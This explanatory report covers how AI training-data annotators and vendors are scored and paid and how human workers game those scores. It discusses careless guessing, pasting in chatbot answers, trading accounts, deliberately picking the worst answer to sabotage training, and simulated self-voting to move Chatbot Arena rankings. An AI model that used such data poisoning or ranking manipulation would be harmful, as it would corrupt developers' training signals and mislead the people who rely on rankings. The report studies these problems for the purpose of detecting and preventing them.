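# How Scores for Data Annotators and Training-Data Suppliers Can Be Gamed

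## How suppliers of feedback and training data are scored and paid

Data annotation is the work of labelling, comparing, rating or writing the material that developers use to train and test AI models. Many annotators, the people paid to do this work, never deal with the developer. They work through a data vendor, a company such as Scale AI, Surge AI or Mercor that recruits annotators, organises their work and sells the resulting datasets. In this report, a buyer is whoever pays for the data and sets the score (a developer, vendor or marketplace), and a supplier is whoever delivers the data (one annotator or a whole vendor).

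Buyers cannot directly observe the quality of the feedback and training data they receive, so they score their suppliers and tie pay, bonuses or continued work to the score. Suppliers can respond by delivering better data or by gaming, which means raising their score or pay without making the data more useful to the buyer.

### What annotators and vendors sell

The trade is large and rather secretive. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, or about $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a magazine feature based on interviews with more than 30 workers, describes vendors competing for eight-figure contracts from about half a dozen AI companies. It also describes annotators who know their customer only as "the client".

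One staple product is the preference label, a judgment of which of two model answers is better. Meta bought over a million of these labels for its Llama 2 models. *Alignment-as-a-service*, an early 2024 article in the newsletter Interconnects, estimated that they cost $6–10 million. Annotators also write answers for a model to imitate, or edit the better of two answers to improve it further.

Around the start of 2025, the mix of annotation work began to change. Dzieza reports that grading had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were still unreliable, except in programming, where a computer can check whether the code runs. To get a similar check for law or finance, developers started paying professionals to write rubrics, which are detailed checklists of what a good answer must contain. Other annotators grade the rubrics, grade chatbot answers against them, or write the ideal answer.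 Some teams build whole datasets. Mercor has had lawyers or bankers create a hundred or more documents for an imaginary company, so that another team could devise tasks set in that company that a model fails.

### From a preference label to a chatbot

Developers want preference labels because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the labels a proxy signal for preferences that developers cannot state precisely. An annotator sees a prompt and two answers and picks one. The developer collects many such choices and trains a reward model on them, a model that predicts which answers people prefer. It gives each answer a number *r*, and the usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns two of these numbers into a probability:

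P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Equal rewards mean an even split, and a reward 2.2 higher for A means that nine people in ten prefer A. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs, but both methods train it to give the kinds of answers that annotators chose.

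Careless labeling also distorts the reward model. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an annotator who, on each item, either reads properly or flips a coin. Suppose nine people in ten would prefer answer A, and annotators read properly 60% of the time. A then wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% of the labels, and the reward gap that fits those labels shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.05, though A still gets the higher reward. A shared habit, such as always picking the longer answer, does more damage because the reward model is trained to reward that habit as if it were a real preference.

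### Why buyers cannot simply pay for quality

The buyer sees the label but not how carefully the annotator read the item, if at all. Many items also have no agreed right answer to check the label against. In *Lecture 8*, a lecture on preference data, Lambert shows two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Two people could read both carefully and choose differently.

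Developers can't learn much about a single annotator from the finished model's performance. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that developers mix datasets from many sources, some of them written by AI, in one training run. To isolate one person's effect, the developer would have to train the model again without that person's labels, and the difference would probably be too small to distinguish from noise. Liu, Wang and colleagues call the final model's performance an "aggregate, delayed, and noisy proxy" for any one annotator's effort.

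Economists call this a principal-agent problem. One party (the principal, here the buyer) pays another (the agent, here the annotator) for work, but only the agent can see how much effort goes into it, and the agent bears the cost. For example, an annotator might earn $4 per comparison and value time at $15 an hour. Careful reading takes ten minutes and so costs $2.50, while a guess takes one minute and costs 25 cents, a saving of $2.25. The buyer checks some of the items and withholds the $4 for a wrong answer. But with two options a guess is right half the time, so even if the buyer checks every item, the annotator does better by guessing, which forfeits $2 on average and saves $2.25.

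Now suppose that an annotator who fails a check also loses the account, and with it future work worth $40. An annotator who guesses on a checked item then loses $22 on average, and the buyer needs to check only about one item in ten to make careful work the better choice. Buyers therefore have a good reason to rely on the threat of removal, as long as careful annotators pass the checks. If a careful annotator fails one check in five because the checker disagrees with the answer, the buyer has to check slightly more than one item in six. The careful annotator can then expect to lose the account after about 30 tasks.

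For *MRMR* (2025), a test of how well AI systems find relevant text and images, annotating a question took ten minutes on average and validating it took four, so validating every question at that pace adds 40% to the working time.

Annotators paid by the hour have no reason to rush and can earn more by working slowly, so vendors track their time and set a target for each task. Some of the workers Dzieza interviewed were so afraid of being removed for slowness that they switched off the tracking software and finished tasks unpaid. An hourly wage with a strict target is close to a price per task, so annotators again have a reason to guess. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America survey of 160 US data workers, more than half of those who had an estimated time per task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately.

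### Scores against known answers, against peers and against a model

The most direct kind of score compares a supplier's work with answers the buyer already trusts. A gold question is a hidden test item whose right answer the buyer knows, and the score is the share of these items the annotator gets right. The answers must be beyond serious dispute, and annotators must not be able to pick out the test items. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of labelling with AI assistance, took four test questions from items on which earlier annotators had agreed very closely. In expert review, the trusted answer comes after the annotator's work. *StoryAlign* (2026), which trained reward models to judge fiction, had reviewers check a random sample after every 50 groups of story ratings. A buyer can use the results of either method to admit or remove people, or to pay those who pass a bonus on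 top of a base wage.

A buyer without trusted answers can score annotators by comparing their answers with one another. This requires several people to judge the same or related items, so the buyer often pays more than once for one label. The simplest method is a majority vote. For *CrossNews-UA* (2025), a dataset of news articles compared across four languages, annotators on the Toloka platform earned 26 cents for each accepted assignment in the main round. An annotator whose answer failed the majority-vote check still received 15 cents if it came with a valid comment. Theorists have also developed subtler payment rules, called peer prediction, that score a report by its statistical relation to other people's reports. These rules are designed to make honesty each person's best choice as long as the others are honest.

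A third approach, data valuation, ignores individual answers and measures how the data changes a model's performance. The buyer trains a model with the dataset and another without it, compares the two on a test, and treats the difference as the dataset's value. This requires extra training runs or a way to estimate their results with less compute, a test that reflects what the buyer wants, and a record of who supplied what. It suits vendors better than single annotators, since a vendor delivers enough data to make a visible difference. Developers already do a rough version of it. In the cycle that people in the industry described to Dzieza, a developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry, buys a batch of chemistry data, and pauses the job until it sees how the batch affects the model. It may then order more, change the order, or go to another vendor. The vendor's next contract therefore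 depends on the score. Some theoretical work ties the payment itself to the trained model's accuracy, and the same measurement could be used to divide a share of revenue among several suppliers.

### Which arrangements are common

Much of the advertised work pays by the hour. The job board AITraining.jobs counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026 in *The AI Training Rate Card*. For US residents working in law, medicine and finance, the median advertised rate ran from $24 on the lowest-paying platform to $300 on the highest. Workers lower down the market, in the Communications Workers of America survey, reported earning a median of $15 an hour. Microtask platforms, which break work into very small pieces, generally pay by the piece. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) reports that most data workers reach such platforms as independent "work providers" rather than through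 an employer. A buyer can also set a price per task with an hourly wage in mind. For *SimulatorArena* (2025), a study of simulated chatbot users, annotators on Amazon's Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 for a mathematics tutoring task and $6.50 for a document task, or around $20 an hour.

The usual penalty is the loss of work. *SimulatorArena* admitted only people with at least 1,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rate, and barred anyone whose submissions failed a check by an AI model or one of the researchers. Because a worker's approval rate carries over from buyer to buyer, each rejection costs far more than the fee for one task. Large vendors are less open about their criteria. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer from about 2024, describes platforms that use algorithms to allocate tasks partly by performance and do not tell workers how the allocation works. According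 to Dzieza, people on Surge AI's platform learn they have been removed when they log in and find no tasks.

Annotators are not always removed because of poor work, though. In an essay excerpted by Longreads, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler says she was hired and fired from seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026, and vendors often end projects because the developer's needs have changed. Annotators who can't tell whether they were removed for a low score or because the project ended learn little about the quality of their work.

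Quality bonuses can be small. *MRMR* reports pay of $7 an hour with a quality adjustment of about 10%, or some 70 cents. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe expert review as the industry's main way of scoring work, and Liu, Cai and colleagues say that current practice relies on an honour code or on cumbersome expert checks. They consider it infeasible to pay individual annotators by the final model's accuracy, because so many sources go into one training run. It is hard to know how often each method is used in the big contracts, because vendors bind their workers to confidentiality.

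### Gaming, carelessness and honest disagreement

Suppliers can fall short of what the buyer wanted in several ways, and a defence against one may not prevent another. The simplest is low effort, where the annotator clicks through without reading, or reads only the first line of each answer and guesses. The annotator benefits from this whenever the time saved outweighs any drop in their score.

Substituting an AI's answers is different, because the answers may be good. An annotator pastes the item into a chatbot and submits the reply as a personal judgment. Vendors forbid this, and Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that OpenAI contractors have lost their work over it. A chatbot may well pass a gold question that a tired person would fail, but the buyer loses the independent human opinion. If ten annotators consult the same chatbot, the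 buyer has paid ten times for one view, and the annotators will appear to agree closely.

In coordinated reporting, annotators settle on answers that will match. They may arrange this in a chat group or fall into a convention, such as always choosing the first answer. Agreement rises, but the buyer learns nothing about the items from the labels.

In strategic construction of data, a supplier shapes a dataset to score well on the buyer's measure. The supplier may submit copies of examples that scored well, pose as several suppliers, or alter examples so that they appear to influence the model more than they do. This can take more work than supplying data honestly, and the supplier is more often a vendor than a single annotator.

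Buyers have to distinguish all of this from honest disagreement, which can be hard. If 60% of people prefer answer A, a careful annotator drawn at random from that population has a 40% chance of contradicting the majority. Two such annotators will agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, compared with 50% for two people flipping coins. When questions are this close, as they often are in preference work, a buyer who looks only at agreement needs a great many items to tell careful annotators from careless ones.

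Bad labels can also be honest mistakes. Liu, Wang and colleagues name exhaustion and lack of expertise as ordinary causes. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. A buyer who removes such workers for low scores and gives their replacements the same instructions and target times should expect much the same mistakes.

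## Evidence of careless and AI-generated labels

Most public evidence of corner-cutting on large, confidential AI contracts comes from journalists. Researchers have measured it more carefully, but on open platforms where people answer surveys or write short texts for a dollar or two. Neither kind of evidence shows how common it is among the annotators who work on the leading developers' models.

### Reports from inside the vendors

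For the September 2026 article on the OpenAI removals, Cox interviewed three contractors on projects that can include more than ten thousand people. One said that people use AI constantly and that nothing gets them removed faster. Another, who admitted using AI for "a little boost", shared a termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Two of the three worked for Mercor. A Mercor spokesperson said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. This evidence is anecdotal, and one contractor's remark that "tons" of people have been caught is a personal impression of a group of thousands, unsupported by any count.

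The internal instructions that Cox obtained are firmer evidence, at least of how reviewers look for AI use. The reviewers, who are also contractors, look for repeated words, frequent em dashes and very fast work, and must judge the overall pattern rather than any single clue. They may not run AI detection tools, which the document describes as unreliable, or use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They may not tell annotators why they are suspicious, since that would teach people what to hide. This secrecy is a reasonable defence, but it leaves a wrongly suspected annotator with nothing specific to answer.

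A fourth contractor, who has worked for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random, or deliberately choosing the worst one to sabotage the training. Sabotage does more damage. Suppose everyone would prefer answer A to answer B. If a tenth of the labels are random, 95% of all labels still favor A, but if a tenth are deliberately wrong, only 90% do. Sabotage is also a poor way to earn a good score, because the saboteur has to read well enough to find the worse answer and then fails any check that has a right one.

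Between March 2023 and April 2024, spam flooded Bulba Experts, a Scale AI program that was supposed to have specialists train Google's AI systems. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises leaked internal documents, obtained by Inc. magazine, that describe contributors submitting gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a chatbot. Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers got paid anyway, and that some of those Scale caught came back by disguising their location. A former manager said that nobody verified the degrees clients had asked for, and that Scale once sent 800 spammers to the manager's team.

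Scale's spokesperson said that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had clear safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. The documents describe the work Scale received, while the claim about safeguards concerns what it delivered. Submitting the spam was gaming if the former contractors are right about the payments, but neither account establishes how much of it reached Google.

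Caught spammers can also return under someone else's name. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, by AlgorithmWatch, documents a trade in accounts on Outlier, Scale's platform for AI training work. Outlier pays more in rich countries, so a worker in Kenya has reason to want a European account. Someone with a European phone number and identity card passes the checks, and the worker then connects through a residential proxy, which makes the traffic appear to come from a home in the account's country. The worker may buy the account or split the wages with its owner.

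The reporters tested this trade twice. Posing as a buyer, they paid $100 for an account that supposedly earned $35 an hour. The seller asked for $50 more and never handed over the account, so some sellers in this market are cheating people who want to work. Posing as an account owner, they offered 40% of the earnings to anyone who would do the tasks, and heard from six people in Kenya. One said a Canadian owner was already paying him half of the earnings. Another complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates flagged accounts promptly. The size of the trade is unknown.

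Someone using a borrowed account may still produce good labels. The man with the Canadian account said that poor work gets accounts suspended, and he may well be good at the job. But the buyer's score then describes the account's history and may be little help in judging the person now using it. Annotators also have less reason to fear removal, and so to be careful, if they can buy a replacement account. For example, an annotator who would otherwise lose $40 of future work loses only about $10 if a new account costs $10.

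### Measured AI use on open platforms

For an early measurement in June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (*Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper to about 100 words. Summarising is an unusually easy task to hand to a chatbot, because the worker can copy the instructions and the text from the page in one go. This saves the worker several minutes of close reading. A chatbot saves less time on preference labels, because a careless annotator can click on an answer faster than they can paste two answers into a chatbot.

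General-purpose detectors worked badly on these summaries. GPTZero, a commercial detector, recognised only six of ten that the researchers had made with ChatGPT. The researchers therefore trained their own classifier on human summaries from before ChatGPT and on ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts. It classified 99% of test examples correctly. They then used it on 46 new summaries by 44 workers. It rated 21 of the summaries (46%) as at least 50% likely to be AI-written, and 15 of those (33% of the total) as at least 98% likely.

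The widely quoted range of 33 to 46% therefore comes from applying two cut-offs to the same 46 texts. With so few texts, the statistical margins around the two figures run from 20 to 61%. The researchers also recorded keystrokes to check the classifier's results. It classified as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. Pasting alone was weak evidence of AI use, because many workers had pasted phrases from the abstract itself. But of 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the abstract, the classifier labelled ten as AI-written.

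In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, the same group (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) then studied workers on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for academic research. They estimated that 33 to 35% of 168 people had used AI to write the same kind of summary. They then split 720 people into nine groups to test ways of preventing it. The estimate was 27.6% with no preventive measures, 24.0% when workers were directly asked not to use AI, and 15.9% when they were also shown the abstract as an image. Disabling copy and paste worked about as well as the image. Asking workers more gently to summarize in their own words had no clear effect.

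These measures had drawbacks. Preventing copy and paste removed one of the researchers' best clues to who was using AI, and people who received the direct request wrote summaries with fewer of the abstract's key facts. The researchers also couldn't rely on people to admit using AI. Of 31 people with the most telling signs of AI use, such as an impossibly fast finish or leftover text from ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted it.

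By mid-2025 the estimates for Prolific were lower. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy and flagged people who had copied a question and pasted outside text, who had pasted something for every written answer, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke records from 928 people on Prolific between May and July 2025 and estimated about 9%, which includes other kinds of outsourced answers.

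The drop from a third to a tenth does not show that AI use fell, because the studies used different tasks and methods. The 2023 studies asked for summaries and looked for signs of AI in the text, while the 2025 studies asked survey questions and looked for signs of AI in how people typed. Estimates also depend on what researchers ask. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used AI in some of their survey work, which is compatible with fewer than one in ten using it in any given survey. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that up to 45% of responses in its own studies were AI-assisted. Xu and Malkin treat that figure as an upper bound, because it is based on copying and pasting, which people also do for other reasons.

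The 83.7% for Mechanical Turk is also uncertain, because Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI. About 39% of their Mechanical Turk participants said they had, but some of them may have been ticking boxes at random. Some 41% came from closely related internet addresses, which may indicate coordinated accounts. When the researchers disabled copy and paste for another 51 people there, 29% gave low-quality answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. AI was only part of the platform's quality problem.

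Software can now complete an entire survey without a person. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* checked for this among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It flagged 11 to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on any other platform. The flagged answers looked more like the output of older scripted bots than of modern AI agents. Differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform were several times larger than the effect of agents or AI help.

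Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* adds that Prolific paid for that study, employs two of its authors and built the detection tool. The tool correctly sorted all 249 test surveys, 125 completed by AI and 124 by people. But Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had declined to join the project, objected that outsiders cannot examine the tool. The low figures for other platforms are plausible, but they come from a company that sells access to human respondents.

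Studies have reached different conclusions about whether AI users give worse answers. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, participants flagged for AI use outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. Xu and Malkin found that only 67% of their flagged participants passed a reading-comprehension question, compared with 91% of the rest. However, 41 of these 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk, so the comparison is largely between two platforms. Xu and Malkin suspect that some of the flagged participants used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves.

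None of these studies measured gaming. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including people they suspected of using AI, so using a chatbot could save workers effort but could not raise their pay. AI use is not by itself gaming, and it may even improve the data. In the 2023 Prolific study, the summaries classified as AI-written kept 40% of the key terms from the original abstracts, compared with 31% for the human ones. That made them better for a buyer who wanted accurate summaries, but useless for one who wanted to know how people summarise.

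### Why annotators disagree about preferences

Pasting leaves traces, but a preference label is a single click. Buyers often look at agreement instead, usually with a statistic called kappa that corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people agree on 70% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

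By this measure, agreement in well-known preference datasets is low. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref, where four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, where three to five annotators judged each of 12,000 pairs. Its version of kappa treats "slightly better" against "much better" as a smaller disagreement than opposite choices. Even with pairs that had only ties or slight preferences not counted as disagreements, annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of all pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

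Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the disputed pairs to look for possible causes of disagreement. In one pair, the prompt was whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers were 356 and 53 words long. Answer length played a part in 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and unclear prompts in about a fifth. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste, not annotators' mistakes.

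That is probably right, but their method could not have found much carelessness, because they looked only at the answers and did not observe the annotators working. If someone had guessed on the necklace question, the dispute would still have looked like a difference of taste about length, because the two answers differed in length. A reader can find a plausible reason to prefer either answer in almost any pair.

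A small experiment provides better evidence that careful people disagree. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) recruited four computer science students who were keen on the subject, gave them unlimited time and let them ask questions. The students compared answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system, and judged thesis, organisation, reasoning, perspectives and style separately. Their agreement, measured by kappa, never rose above 0.28 and was sometimes below zero, so a buyer who dismissed annotators for low agreement would have dismissed these students.

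Instructions also affect agreement. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for models that judge answers about images, told its expert annotators to look for omissions as well as errors and to concentrate on major ones. All three annotators then agreed about correctness on 75% of items, up from 61%, and the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. A buyer who scored annotators on agreement before the change would have penalised them for the buyer's own vague instructions. Some tasks and teams evidently reach much higher agreement than MultiPref. *TaP* (2025), which built preference data with the help of AI, reports agreement of nearly 80% between its human annotators and gives 60 to 75% as the usual range.

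### Telling low effort from honest disagreement

A buyer can check whether people label consistently by showing them the same pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, ten people returned after three days to repeat 75 comparisons of answers to their own questions. They chose the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Because the answers were written for them, they were as well placed as anyone to know which they preferred.

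Ignoring ties, annotators who each make their usual choice 80% of the time would give the same answer twice on 68% of pairs, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with identical tastes who were this inconsistent would also agree with each other on only 68% of pairs. Much of the disagreement between annotators may therefore come from each annotator's own inconsistency.

Repeated items can expose guessing, because someone who flips a coin matches their own earlier answer half the time. But careful annotators match theirs only 68% of the time, so the two are hard to tell apart with few repeats. With ten repeats, about one guesser in six would match seven times or more, while nearly one careful annotator in five would match five times or fewer. A buyer needs dozens of repeats per annotator to distinguish them reliably. Even then, repeats won't catch an annotator who always picks the longer answer,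 because that annotator will choose the same answer each time.

Inconsistency has other causes too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers out of 100. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, another annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Ghafouri and colleagues think many such ratings come from people who have no real opinion but must enter a number, or who form an opinion on the spot. Inattention could explain some of them, but they found inconsistency even among annotators who passed attention checks.

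Removing inconsistent annotators can also shift the labels in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average. Filtering out the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. It is still unclear whether this filtering produces a better reward model.

Response time is more useful as evidence when it is very short. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, the two necklace answers take about a minute and 40 seconds to read, so an annotator who chooses within ten seconds has not read them both. A long response time proves nothing, because the annotator may have been doing something else. Speed is not a dependable sign of AI use either, although the reviewers on OpenAI's projects treat it as one. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected AI users took a median of about ten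 minutes and the others about six, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Buyers can also compare crowd workers with experts. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes how MultiPref gave each pair to two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two crowd workers, and recorded how long each person took. If the experts agree with each other but the crowd workers don't, the question probably has an answer that a knowledgeable or careful person could find. If the experts also disagree, low agreement among the crowd workers is not evidence against them. But a gap between the groups doesn't show whether the crowd workers lacked effort or knowledge, since a conscientious annotator without a chemistry degree may get a chemistry question wrong. To tell the difference, a buyer needs items that any careful reader can judge, which can come from hidden questions with known answers.

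Researchers sometimes combine several checks. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* collected 972 preference judgments on Prolific, where annotators were paid $14 an hour. It discarded 151 of them, or about 16%, because a pair was incomplete, the annotator had failed an attention check, or the annotator's behaviour looked abnormal in some other way. Not all of the discarded judgments were necessarily careless.

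### Careless votes in open chatbot comparisons

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The votes produce a ranking that developers have used to advertise their models. Nobody pays the voters, so they lose nothing by guessing instead of reading carefully.

Zhao and colleagues took 55,000 published votes on 64 models, assumed they were all sincere, and replaced some with random ones. With 10% random votes, one of the three models they tracked rose five places, another fell five and the third stayed where it was. They then simulated a developer voting for its own model. With 10% of votes cast this way, the three models rose four, nine and seven places. Such a developer would first have to recognise its model's answers, which their method did at least 91% of the time. They also used a computer program to cast 100 votes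 on the live site, which accepted them. All 100 were ties, to avoid distorting the ranking.

The changes in the ranking are simulated, and the paper offers no way to estimate how many real votes are careless. Random votes can look just like sincere votes on close questions. The paper suggests looking at a voter's whole record, because people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better overall. A careless voter's choices would not produce a sensible ranking. This check requires many votes per person. A vendor has that many from its annotators, but a public website may not have them from a casual visitor.

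### What bad labels do to a trained model

Experiments on this question usually corrupt some existing labels on purpose, so the researcher knows exactly how many are wrong. In an often-cited 2024 result, Gao, Alon and Metzler found that flipping 10% more of the labels can cut a model's performance by 30%. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), which cites this result, measures performance by win rate, or how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a rival's.

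Later work on reward models found milder effects from bad labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones and tested the trained models on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs where guessing would score about 0.5. With a quarter of the labels random, the reward model scored 0.804, close to its score with clean labels. It scored 0.757 with half the labels random and 0.532 with all of them random. As the random share rose from a quarter to a half, the score on reasoning questions fell from 0.722 to 0.619, while the score on safety questions barely fell.

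The two results conflict less than they appear to, partly because replacing half the labels with random ones makes only about a quarter of all labels wrong. The tests also measure different things. A reward model passes RewardBench if it scores the better answer higher, even when random labels have shrunk the gap between the scores. A chatbot's training also uses the size of that gap, so noise may harm the chatbot even if it barely affects the reward model's test results.

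Systematic labelling errors are harder to correct than random ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared labels flipped at random with labels flipped according to length, in favour of shorter answers. When the length-based flips reached 20% or more, an existing training method meant to correct for bad labels by explicitly modelling the noise did worse than ordinary, uncorrected training. A buyer who assumes that careless annotators err at random may therefore choose a correction that makes the model worse if the annotators share a habit.

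It remains unclear how much noise real datasets contain. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset from Anthropic, are noisy. If all of those labels were mistakes, the annotators did little better than chance, since coin flips would be wrong 50% of the time. But the estimate may also include honest minority views, which are compatible with careful work, so it is almost useless as a measure of carelessness.

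### Better AI labels, bad jobs and false accusations

On some tasks a chatbot's labels are as good as a person's or better. In *TaP*, agreement between human and AI annotators reached 90% in the best case, higher than agreement between the humans. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) checked several labelling methods against a set of trusted human labels. AI labelling under human guidance matched them best, ahead of people alone and AI alone. An annotator who quietly consults a chatbot and thinks about its answer might be producing labels of similar quality.

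The result is different when the buyer wants a particular person's view. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI judge that could see users' stored memories predicted their clear preferences only 59.6% of the time. It also favoured personalised answers much more often than the users did. A large dataset of such labels would train a model to bring up people's private details more than they like. AI answers also resemble one another. In the 2023 Prolific study, the summaries classified as AI-written scored 46% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27% for the human ones. A developer that wants a chatbot's opinion can also get it directly from the chatbot, probably for less money than it would pay annotators.

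The contractor who lost work for using AI explained to Cox that the job brought no joy and no sense of contributing to society. Others blame the way vendors organise the work. The survey of US data workers supports this view, as respondents complained about poor training and short target times. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, a critical essay on casilli.fr, accuses Scale AI of deliberately giving people tasks that did not match their skills to justify low pay. This is one critic's accusation, but such a mismatch would produce bad labels however hard people tried.

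Raters also suspect people who have done nothing wrong. In Xu and Malkin's survey, a fifth of the participants whom two human raters suspected of using AI had neither pasted text in a suspicious way nor reported using AI. Some of them may still have used it, but most of the human answers that the raters misjudged came from Prolific, where few participants seemed to use AI.

A method of detecting AI use that seems reliable on a platform where most annotators cheat can be unfair on one where most are honest, because more of the people it accuses will be innocent. Suppose that 8% of a thousand annotators use AI, and that a reviewer catches 90% of them and wrongly accuses 5% of the rest. The reviewer then accuses 72 users and 46 innocent people, so nearly four in ten of the accused are innocent. If 80% used AI, the same reviewer would accuse 720 users and 10 innocent people.

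Vendors do make such errors. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes publicly accessible spreadsheets in which Scale labelled some workers as "cheating" and listed others as "mistakenly banned". During the trouble on the Google project, according to Landymore, Scale advised supervisors to check submissions with ZeroGPT, the type of detector that OpenAI's reviewers are not allowed to use. Memos also called for refusing or removing contributors from Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya, Venezuela and other countries. Such a rule removes careful annotators along with spammers, and a spammer could evade it by renting a European account.

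## Checking annotators with hidden questions

When a buyer mixes gold questions into the ordinary work and pays a bonus to annotators who get enough of them right, annotators have a reason to be careful with every item, as long as they can't tell which items are gold questions. The buyer no longer has to infer carelessness from speed, writing style or disagreement.

Developers used hidden questions before ChatGPT existed. In 2019 OpenAI was training GPT-2, an early language model, on human preferences. It wanted about 5,000 labels an hour, each within 30 minutes, which left no time for annotators to check one another's work. According to Scale AI's *OpenAI achieves 1M data points/week with low-latency, high-quality human preference labeling*, Scale AI had trusted annotators create hidden gold tasks, and its software gave these to the other annotators to detect drops in quality.

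Many research projects use a simpler version, the instructed check, which tells the annotator which answer to select. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, put three such checks in every batch of 30 posts and discarded the work of anyone who failed two. There were only two labels, so half of all annotators who guessed would pass. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, required a score of 80% on its checks and excluded a candidate who got two out of three. It also excluded a candidate who passed the checks but agreed with the other annotators hardly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.13) on whether comments were negative. An instructed check can show that someone is reading the text, but it doesn't require them to judge the content.

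### What a pass mark can detect

Suppose a buyer uses 20 gold questions with two possible answers each and sets the pass mark at 16. A careful annotator gets 95% right on average, and someone who reads half the items carefully and flips a coin on the rest gets 72.5%. The table shows how often each would pass with 20 gold questions and with 80, with the pass mark at 80% in both cases.

| Annotator | Share right | Passes with 20 questions | Passes with 80 questions |
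|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 0.997 | above 0.999 |
| Pastes in a chatbot's answers | 90% | 0.96 | 0.998 |
| Careful half the time | 72.5% | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 0.006 | below 0.001 |

Twenty hidden questions are plenty to catch someone who never reads the tasks, but nearly a third of the half-careful annotators still collect the bonus. That share drops to 8% with 80 questions and would be about 2% with 160. The chatbot user is more likely to pass a longer test, because their 90% accuracy is above the pass mark and bad luck is less likely to pull their score below it.

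### Why annotators settle just above the mark

In the table, each person's level of care is fixed. Liu, Cai and colleagues assume that annotators choose how careful to be after seeing how the buyer pays. In one version of their model, an effort parameter θ between 0 and 1 is the share of items that the annotator reads properly, and the annotator flips a coin on the rest. For written answers, θ is the average quality of the writing.

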